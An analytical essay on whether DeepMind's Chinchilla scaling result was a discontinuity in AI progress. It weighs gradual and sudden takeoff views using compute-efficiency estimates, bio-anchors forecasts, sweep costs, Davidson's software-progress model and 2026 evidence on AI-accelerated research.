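AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. Its survey of past technologies looked for jumps worth ten years or more. The measure is useful here because it accounts for how fast the field was already moving. A doubling represents many years of progress in a field that improves by 5% a year, but less than a year of progress in one that triples annually.

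Applying the measure to Chinchilla requires knowing how fast algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given performance. The only well-known estimate before 2022 came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, had halved about every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated a halving time of about eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year.

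| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain of 1.6 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 11 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| Halving every 8 months (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 5 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The first row is closest to an "earlier rate", because the language-model estimates include years after Chinchilla, and the 2024 study's data include Chinchilla's own gain. Even in that row, the largest figure is under three years. A ten-year jump would have required a gain of about 180-fold at the slowest of these rates and over 30,000-fold at the eight-month rate.

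The best models also improve because developers spend more on them. If training compute doubles every six months and better algorithms halve the compute required every eight, effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 a year, or 2.2 over the four months between Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla used 1.17 times Gopher's compute and, on the re-estimated fit, used it about twice as efficiently. That is a 2.3-fold gain in effective compute, in line with the trend. The published fit gives a 4.6-fold gain, which puts Chinchilla three or four months ahead of it.

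Whether Chinchilla looks like a discontinuity depends more on the choice of axis than on the choice of rate. Chinchilla is a sharp break on the graph of model size against performance that Cotra proposed in 2021, because it beat Gopher at a quarter of the size. It also comes close to Christiano's threshold of a change worth a tenfold larger model, since the re-estimated fit implies that a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need to be about eight times Gopher's size to match Chinchilla.

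Model size is a poor measure for this purpose, though, because developers were unlikely to keep training on 300 billion tokens. When discussing EfficientZero, both men had wanted to know how much more of a scarce resource the old method would need to match the new one, and for language models in 2022 that resource was compute.

The amount of training text shows an even sharper break. It had hardly changed for almost two years, then increased by a factor of 4.7. Nardo predicted a similar jump in data across the whole field, with a matching drop in model size, while total compute stayed on its existing trend. That was a discontinuity in how developers divided their compute budgets, and it need not have caused a discontinuity in what their models could do.

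### The gradualist reading

Other writers drew the two readings that follow, and neither should be taken as Christiano's or Yudkowsky's own verdict on Chinchilla.

A gradualist would emphasize that the gain was modest, lay on a smooth curve, and was soon matched by competitors. DeepMind measured the better split between model size and training data in small models and extrapolated the trend by two orders of magnitude. Chinchilla then outperformed Gopher, as the team had predicted. Someone with access to the small runs could have forecast the result months earlier. The kind of breakthrough that worries people who expect a discontinuous takeoff would presumably give less warning.

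Later history fits this reading reasonably well. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that the scaling laws have mostly held and counts only two kinks in the history of AI through February 2026, neither of which is Chinchilla. The first, around 2010, was in the size of training runs. The second, around 2024, was in the length of the tasks models could complete, and came when they began to use much more compute while answering.

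Some evidence also suggests that designs differ less than one might expect. In a 2024 discussion of scaling laws, one participant pointed to a published comparison of five language-model designs, including GPT-3's and LLaMA's, in which the compute needed to reach a given perplexity varied by a factor of only about six. The curves also rarely crossed, so a better design seems to act like a fixed multiplier on compute, at least over the range tested. This suggests that a new design would shift the line by a few years at most.

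A supporter of the discontinuity account can answer that progress is smooth only within each recipe. The Kaplan rule also had a smooth curve. When DeepMind found a better recipe, researchers moved to a new smooth curve and kept describing progress as smooth. This is a fair complaint about how people talk, but it has limited force while the curves differ by a factor of 2 to 4, though it would matter a great deal if they differed by a factor of 100.

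A smooth fall in loss need not mean a smooth rise in ability either. Among the models of 2020 to 2022, a larger predicted fall in loss did not always bring a larger gain on MMLU. Gopher had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on no more text, and the loss formula predicts a fall of only 0.009 between them with either set of constants. MMLU scores rose by 16 points. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the predicted fall is about three to six times larger (0.026 with the re-estimated constants and 0.056 with the published ones), but MMLU scores rose by less than 8 points, about half as much.

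Differences in training text probably explain much of this, because the formula counts tokens regardless of their content. Books made up 27% of Gopher's text and only 16% of GPT-3's, according to Shah's summary of both DeepMind papers in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). But ability was uneven even among models trained on the same text. The Gopher models all trained on the same number of tokens, and the larger ones did much better in medicine, science and the humanities but improved little, or even got worse, in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. When neither model was given worked examples, Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher ranged from nothing on PIQA to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

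An average can therefore change gradually while particular skills change a lot. This weakens the inference from smooth loss to smooth progress, and people who expect surprises can fairly cite it, but it does not show that the surprises will be large. None of Chinchilla's scores on these tests suggests that it had fully gained an ability Gopher lacked.

Some people who expect an abrupt takeoff think this evidence is irrelevant. They expect gradual improvement until AI systems can do AI research by themselves, followed by a jump to superintelligence within months. They expect the jump because of how fast such systems could work, not because of irregular progress beforehand. A smooth record in 2022 was as likely on this account as on the gradual one, so the likelihood ratio is one. The objection is sound, but anyone who makes it gives up an argument Yudkowsky used in 2021, that history is already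 full of such jumps.

### The discontinuity reading

The result looked dramatic to many people when it came out. *Is the Scaling Race Finally On*, a post from about a week later, called the paper a "bombshell". A year earlier, its writer had predicted a phase of massive scaling, but one laboratory after another had then replicated GPT-3 without going far beyond its size.

On the discontinuous account, how the gain came about matters more than its size. Laboratories with large budgets and strong researchers had trusted a wrong rule for about two years, until Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. If such an error could persist in the most expensive part of training, there could be others, and correcting some of them might yield far more than a factor of 2. Yudkowsky's remark about people failing to notice things describes the episode better than Christiano's claim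 that state-of-the-art projects have already found the easy improvements.

Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher but took about as much compute to train, so the comparison is less impressive than the difference in size suggests. In a 2023 discussion, one commenter asked whether it wouldn't be "a pretty big win for Eliezer" if somebody matched an older model with a tenth of the size and training compute. That would be a stronger case than Chinchilla, but the closest example in this history, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model, used about a quarter of GPT-3's compute and came almost three years after it.

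Christiano had also said that big applications from clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view before transformative AI was close. He gave the example of a trick from the Atari paper turning out to be the crucial ingredient in robotics, where much larger and better-funded teams were working. Chinchilla does not fit that description, because a leading laboratory found the correction in its own main line of work, after more than 400 training runs, and the product was a better version of something that already existed.

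Nobody noticed the inefficiency for two years, which counts against the strong claim that frontier laboratories have no easy improvements left, because the fix was simple once somebody looked. It is weaker evidence against what Christiano said in November 2021, because anyone who expects a twofold saving whenever a few good researchers think about architectures already believes that current methods waste about half their compute. The published fit, the only one available in 2022, made the waste look closer to three-quarters, so readers then had more reason to be surprised than readers do now that Besiroglu and colleagues have re-estimated the constants.

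The size of the gain therefore slightly favours the gradualist account, while the survival of the error slightly favours the discontinuity account. If a reader thinks such a long-lived error was twice as likely under the discontinuity account, the combined evidence favours that account by about 1.7 to 1, after allowing for the 1.15 to 1 from the size of the gain. If the reader thinks the error was equally likely under both, the evidence favours the gradualist account by 1.15 to 1, and neither ratio is large enough that it should change a reader's view much.

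### Earlier arrival and more abrupt arrival

Nardo opens the essay by asking, among other questions, whether Chinchilla should move people towards gradual or sudden takeoff. The essay then lists eight effects, none of which answers that question. Most concern when powerful AI will arrive, and the rest concern what models learn, which tasks they will master first and who will have the data. In much of the 2022 discussion, people likewise changed their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive and treated the change as evidence about whether progress would be gradual or sudden.

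Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI and when developers could afford it. In one group of estimates, she set the model's size by comparison with the computation in a human brain, then used a scaling law to work out how much data a model of that size needs. Her central assumption was that data grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but after Chinchilla, a power of 1 looked better. One reader worked out that, with this change, a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need ten times as much compute as under Cotra's assumption, since 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10.

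Another reader, who also reset the starting point to DeepMind's 21.2 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model, found that the median requirement rose by 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about 300 times. Cotra's assumptions implied that useful compute would grow 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a factor of 10 delays the forecast by 1.8 years and a factor of 300 by about 4.5 years, even though the Chinchilla discovery made training more efficient.

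In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah noted that this happens only if someone updates just the data parameter in Cotra's framework, while simple extrapolation of progress brings the date forward. Shah was unsure whether to reduce the required model size to compensate, since the reasoning behind that size had little to do with scaling laws. Another commenter said the framework always makes the date depend on a sufficiently expensive model, and doesn't account for how models of that cost kept improving.

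Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, drew the opposite conclusion about dates in a comment on the newsletter. Pope reasoned that if the best models need many tokens per parameter, then human brains are undertrained too, at least on text. A properly trained model with far fewer parameters than the brain might therefore match human performance. Shah called this a reasonable way to update but objected that biological learning might be better than artificial learning and follow a different scaling law. In Pope's favour, Shah added that doubling the length of childhood probably reduces an animal's evolutionary fitness more than doubling the size of its brain, because a longer childhood gives it more time to die before it reproduces. In a neural network, doubling the training data takes the same extra compute as doubling the number of parameters.

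To test Pope's argument with numbers, suppose the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, each counted as a parameter, and a person takes in 3.65 billion tokens over fifty years. Keeping the product of parameters and tokens the same, but using 20 tokens per parameter, gives a model with 135 billion parameters trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than PaLM used. Developers have since trained many models with more compute than this, and the early ones fell short of people in some areas, so the literal version of the argument fails. Two likely reasons are Shah's objection and the fact that most of what a person learns from is not text.

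These arguments all concern when powerful AI will arrive. A delay of 4.5 years does not make the approach to it any smoother, and Pope's smaller models could just as easily arrive through a long series of slightly weaker ones. Cotra treated timing and abruptness separately in her August 2022 update. She moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because of a lower bar for transformative AI and faster progress on benchmarks. She still did not expect a discontinuous jump from somebody stumbling upon a deep core of intelligence.

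Alexander's retrospective makes a similar division on a larger scale. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Cotra's forecast and a later version of it. Crox used Epoch AI's figures for actual progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Computing also grew faster than forecast, so useful compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. When Crox put the corrected figures into the later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

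Chinchilla accounts for only a small part of that miss. The gap between 30% and 200% a year compounds to a factor of about 150 over six years. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold gain is 14% of that gap and a 3.9-fold gain is 27%. At Cotra's assumed rate of 30%, even the twofold gain equals more than two and a half years of progress. Chinchilla would therefore have looked like a sizeable jump to anyone who accepted that rate, but most of the apparent jump came from underestimating ordinary progress.

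Yudkowsky had criticised the forecast in 2021, and Alexander judges him partly right. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a new paradigm first, and that timing now looks about right. But he also expected a shift too fundamental to count as algorithmic progress, and by Alexander's account none has happened. Cotra was wrong about the date but has so far been mostly right that progress would be smooth enough to measure. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the essay, maintains that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands, because the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI requires, and Cotra got that badly wrong. This objection may be right, but it also concerns the date.

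### The older dispute with Hanson

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky raises the related question of whether progress comes from insight or resources. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn compared their predictions and judged Hanson the clear winner on what may be the central trend of recent AI. Yudkowsky had played down the value of running old methods more vigorously, but according to 1a3orn, modern deep learning began more or less that way, and algorithms have achieved almost nothing without huge amounts of compute.

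The usual example is AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, more than 10 points lower than the runner-up's. Its main components already existed, but graphics chips made it practical to train a deeper network than before.

One commenter replied that researchers' time had been the real constraint for most of the period. If researchers in 2008 had been given a batch of modern AI chips, the commenter argued, they would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, but with the paper that introduced the transformer they could have made a lot of progress on the hardware of the time. Nobody can simply run the methods of ten or fifteen years ago on more chips, in the commenter's view, and working out how to scale a method is itself an algorithmic innovation. Another commenter responded that even on the estimates most favourable to Yudkowsky, compute accounted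 for about half of progress, much more than he had allowed for.

Epoch AI's figures, as Alexander reports them, support the even division. Compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so on a logarithmic scale compute supplied 54% of the growth and algorithms 46%. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues later estimated, their share rises to 58%.

Chinchilla is hard to place in this division because Hanson's supporters and Yudkowsky's can both claim it with some justification. It was an insight that needed no new hardware. But it was about how to allocate compute, DeepMind needed hundreds of training runs to establish it, and it was most useful to whoever had the largest compute budget.

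Even if we knew how much of AI progress came from resources and how much from algorithms, we still wouldn't know whether that progress was gradual or discontinuous. AlexNet succeeded largely because of greater resources, yet it was one of the more abrupt events in the field's history, while the algorithmic improvements that Cotra underestimated came from many sources over several years.

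## Judging whether AI systems could find such corrections quickly

Researchers took about two years to notice that they were splitting their compute badly. AI systems doing the same research might find the next mistake of that size in weeks, and another soon after. A twofold gain every month would multiply effective compute by 2¹², or about 4,100, in a year without any new chips. By the estimates above, hardware spending and ordinary algorithmic progress together multiplied it by about 11 a year. A series of corrections, each no larger than Chinchilla's, could therefore raise capability abruptly.

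How quickly AI systems could find such corrections depends on how many mistakes remain, which nobody knows, and on how much computation it takes to find each one. AI systems can supply extra ideas and labour on existing hardware, but not extra experiments. If every correction needs training runs nearly as large as those used for the largest models, the supply of chips will limit the pace however good the researchers are.

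### What DeepMind's experiments cost

DeepMind's fixed-compute method used nine budgets: 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 6 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰, 6 × 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. One model at each budget takes 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Mlodozeniec and Frei worked with 123 runs from these experiments, or about 14 model sizes per budget, which gives:

(123/9) × 5.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 7 × 10²² FLOP

This is 12% of Gopher's training budget. With ten model sizes per compute budget, it would be 9%. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), all 245 runs that Epoch AI recovered were fixed-compute runs, which would raise the figure to 24%. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs from both of their other methods, so the recovered runs probably come from both. These figures assume the same number of model sizes at every compute budget. The largest compute budget accounts for 59% of the total,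 so adding or removing a few runs there would change these percentages most.

The sweep cost about $330,000 at the price per operation implied by the $12 million estimate for PaLM. The re-estimated fit implies that Google wasted about $5 million on PaLM alone. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model on 2,048 chips in 21 days. Those chips could have run the whole sweep in under three days if they had trained small models as efficiently as large ones.

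DeepMind trained more than 400 models. If the others used as much compute on average as the fixed-compute runs, the whole programme took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 40% of the compute used to train Gopher. Training Chinchilla to confirm the result then took more than twice as much compute as that programme. But Chinchilla also became DeepMind's best language model, so the company is unlikely to have counted its training as a research cost.

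In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes blames the delay partly on the cost of the sweep. A university certainly couldn't have afforded it. But the largest fixed-compute runs each used about one two-hundredth of Gopher's compute, and a laboratory that could afford to train Gopher could also afford the sweep.

A much smaller sweep would probably have exposed the error too. The six smallest budgets cover a fiftyfold range of compute. Over that range, the best model size should grow about 17 times if the Kaplan exponent of 0.73 is right and about 7 times if the exponent is 0.49. That difference would have been hard to miss, provided the training settings suited small models. At 14 sizes per budget, these six budgets take 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1% of Gopher's training compute. However, researchers would have to extrapolate by a factor of 1,900 instead of 190 to reach Gopher's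 budget. An error of 0.03 in the exponent would then shift the recommended model size by about 25%, which is small compared with the original error of several hundred per cent.

Byrnes's other suggestion, that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, is better supported. The table applies the re-estimated constants to a developer who exactly follows DeepMind's interpretation of the Kaplan rule.

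| Training compute (FLOP) | Model size, as a multiple of the best size | Compute used, as a multiple of what the best split needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10²³ | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 14 | 8.8 |

At 10²¹ FLOP, the bad split between model size and training data raises the loss by less than 0.01, so a researcher comparing losses in small models would have had little reason to choose the better split. The trend in the best model size was visible much earlier than the compute saving, but only if a researcher set out to measure it.

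### Gains that appear only at scale

The Epoch AI guest essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into two kinds. A compute-independent advance already helps small models and keeps helping as they grow. A compute-dependent advance does little for small models, or even harms them, and helps only with a lot of compute. If the important advances are of this second kind, AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips will have trouble finding them.

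Josephson's team at the University of Chicago added several well-known improvements to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. They stabilise the numbers inside the network, encode word positions and use memory more efficiently. Josephson puts the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at large scale at 10 to 50. A compute-dependent advance can go unappreciated, as multi-query attention did. It reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, but its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint. It became valuable later, when models were larger.

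Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent advances. That share looks too high, because on a logarithmic scale a 3.5-fold gain combined with a 10- to 50-fold gain still makes up 24% to 35% of the total. Josephson also classified the advances partly by reading the literature, without testing each one at several scales.

Chinchilla's benefit clearly depends on compute, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that it grows with scale. Its discovery looks more compute-independent, because DeepMind measured the trend in models much smaller than Gopher, and a sweep using less compute would have been enough. An improvement whose benefit grows with scale therefore does not have to be discovered at full scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had made a similar objection to Josephson, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments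 and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer laboratories now train at the frontier. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" has changed, since an experiment on hundreds of modern chips would once have been an enormous run.

The reply is somewhat persuasive here. DeepMind's largest fixed-compute runs each used a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, an amount that only a frontier laboratory would consider small. Small experiments also led to the original mistake, because OpenAI got its exponent of 0.73 from small models with unsuitable settings. An automated researcher tuning recipes on small runs could introduce similar errors faster than it removed them. Someone has to check a candidate rule at larger scale before relying on it to train a frontier model.

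The compute needed for a sweep has also grown with the models. Re-examining a scaling rule for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would take a sweep of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if a laboratory used the same proportions as DeepMind. If the laboratory used as much compute for experiments as for the run itself, it could do eight such sweeps, or about 80 of the smaller kind. Ten thousand AI researchers would not raise either number unless they designed better experiments. They could, however, give all 80 sweeps enough attention, whereas the Chinchilla paper had 22 authors and settled one question.

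Improvements in training data may be easier to find this way. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from those years, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a researcher could test them separately. The compute used in DeepMind's sweep would be enough for about 7,000 runs of this size.

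Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by trying them. They also warn that the gain from better data may shrink in large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text without much harm, and that their measure doesn't capture how model research made very large runs possible. The difficult case for automated research would therefore be the reverse of Chinchilla, a change that looks excellent in a thousand small runs but does little in the large one.

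### Davidson's model of software progress

Davidson also wrote the Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speed. In this line of work, software is a quantity that research increases, with returns that diminish as the easy ideas run out. A parameter r describes how quickly they diminish. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual estimate:

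r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If research inputs double and efficiency doubles as well, r is 1. The number matters once AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, because better software then means more or faster AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest version, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it, but the workforce has also doubled, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

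2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last and progress keeps accelerating, whereas if r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer and progress keeps slowing. This version of the formula leaves out experiments, so a shortage of chips for sweeps would make real progress slower than the formula implies.

A one-off correction has a limited effect in this model. If someone finds a twofold gain by chance, without extra research, the AI workforce doubles and every later doubling takes half as long. But r, which determines whether successive doublings get shorter or longer, stays the same. Chinchilla would therefore bring an explosion closer if one was coming anyway, but would not cause one.

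However, corrections like Chinchilla can distort the estimate of r. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it halves 4.5 times in three years, and a twofold correction accounts for one of those halvings. If such corrections will not recur, the growth rate measured over those three years, and r with it, should be 22% lower. Over nine years, the reduction is only 7%. If there will be more corrections of similar size, the estimate needs no adjustment.

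Davidson is concerned with the distortion that Byrnes saw in the eight-month halving time. When a method's advantage grows with scale, later comparisons count the effect of added compute as algorithmic progress, but AI researchers on fixed hardware would not have that added compute. For example, replacing the Kaplan rule gave a 3.6-fold gain at Gopher's compute budget and would give an 8.8-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP without any further discovery.

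Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare each new recipe with the previous one every few months. After a company adopts the Chinchilla split, both recipes in every later comparison use it, so its growing value no longer counts as progress. In one of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company had tested its new methods at the old scale, the gain would have been 2.5-fold.

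On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is 24% less than 3.3. That correction is modest for most purposes, but the threshold for r is 1, and an estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. The bias is harmless only if r starts far enough above 1. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle whether it does.

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff but starts from nearly the opposite premise. Byrnes thinks machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, a view Byrnes loosely associates with Christiano. The alternative view is that thousands of person-years of improvements are always waiting to be found, and that together they would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models mostly supports the first view, which implies that AI researchers would find few corrections to make in today's models.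 But Byrnes expects language models to be replaced eventually by a different kind of AI that needs little compute to train. If researchers quickly approach the efficiency limit there too, capability could rise very fast. Chinchilla provides little evidence about this scenario, because that kind of AI hasn't been invented yet.

### Pretraining progress in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published records of pretraining loss, a model's loss after it learns to predict text but before further training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's figures on 22 November and argued that developers should use the measure to set shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on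 a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute makes loss fall more and more slowly, so a steeper line means that effective compute began to grow faster. How much faster depends heavily on the earlier rate. If loss above its floor falls as a power of effective compute, a slope 7.1 times as steep requires raising the yearly growth factor to the power 7.1, or slightly more as loss nears the floor. If effective compute had been growing 1.3-fold a year before the break, it would have to grow about 6.4-fold a year afterwards, which is fast but ordinary for this field. If it had been growing elevenfold a year, it would have to grow some 25 million-fold a year, which is absurd.

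Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on AI systems doing research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. It fixed the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and then put its unused compute to work in a few quick steps.

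If gw is right, the break came from a single company using up an overhang of both methods and hardware. It would then resemble Chinchilla on a larger scale, and would be evidence that a laboratory's loss curve can bend sharply while its research proceeds at a normal speed. The timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from AI systems. The data are also weak, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period and the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is a measurement artefact but allows that it could be.

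Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, and that neither of two indices combining many benchmarks shows a break matching the one in the loss. METR tentatively explains the mismatch by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for the results.

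Pretraining loss is now less useful for settling the takeoff dispute. It avoids the regulatory and business delays that distort measures of economic output, but it misses a large part of what makes models capable. In 2022, a correction to pretraining affected nearly all of model development, whereas in 2026 a smooth or broken loss curve describes only one of the stages through which AI systems might speed up their own development.

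Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work behind the Kaplan rule and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point about reinforcement learning too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. Better methods can evidently advance the frontier without larger training runs. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as one would expect if finding better methods takes many sweeps. His claim about algorithmic progress concerns total progress, which could come from a hundred small improvements or from two or three large ones.

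A small company has shown how large that total can get. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly half a million dollars. Part of the gap reflects DeepSeek's decision to train on extra text so that its model would be cheaper to use. This explains a factor of at most about 3, counting only active parameters and using the re-estimated fit. The rest is still far larger than Chinchilla's gain, but Magic built it up from many changes over an unstated period. At sixfold a year, a 50-fold gain takes a little over two years. The result supports the idea that leading open recipes leave a lot of performance unused, but it does not show anybody finding the missing part in one step.

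The most direct evidence on AI doing research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that this evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

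nostalgebraist gives one of the rival interpretations in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). On an index of capabilities, each company's models sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate of improvement. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted later. Under either explanation, a doubling of the pace would be gradual by Christiano's standards. But a new training method speeds up progress once, while AI researchers that improve themselves could speed it up repeatedly.

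Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026, the laboratory reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

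An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the two statements are compatible. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a laboratory may need a growing contribution from AI to maintain its old pace. In Davidson's terms, r is then below 1, and automated researchers find corrections steadily while the trend line stays straight. The index would turn upward only if AI's contribution grew faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.
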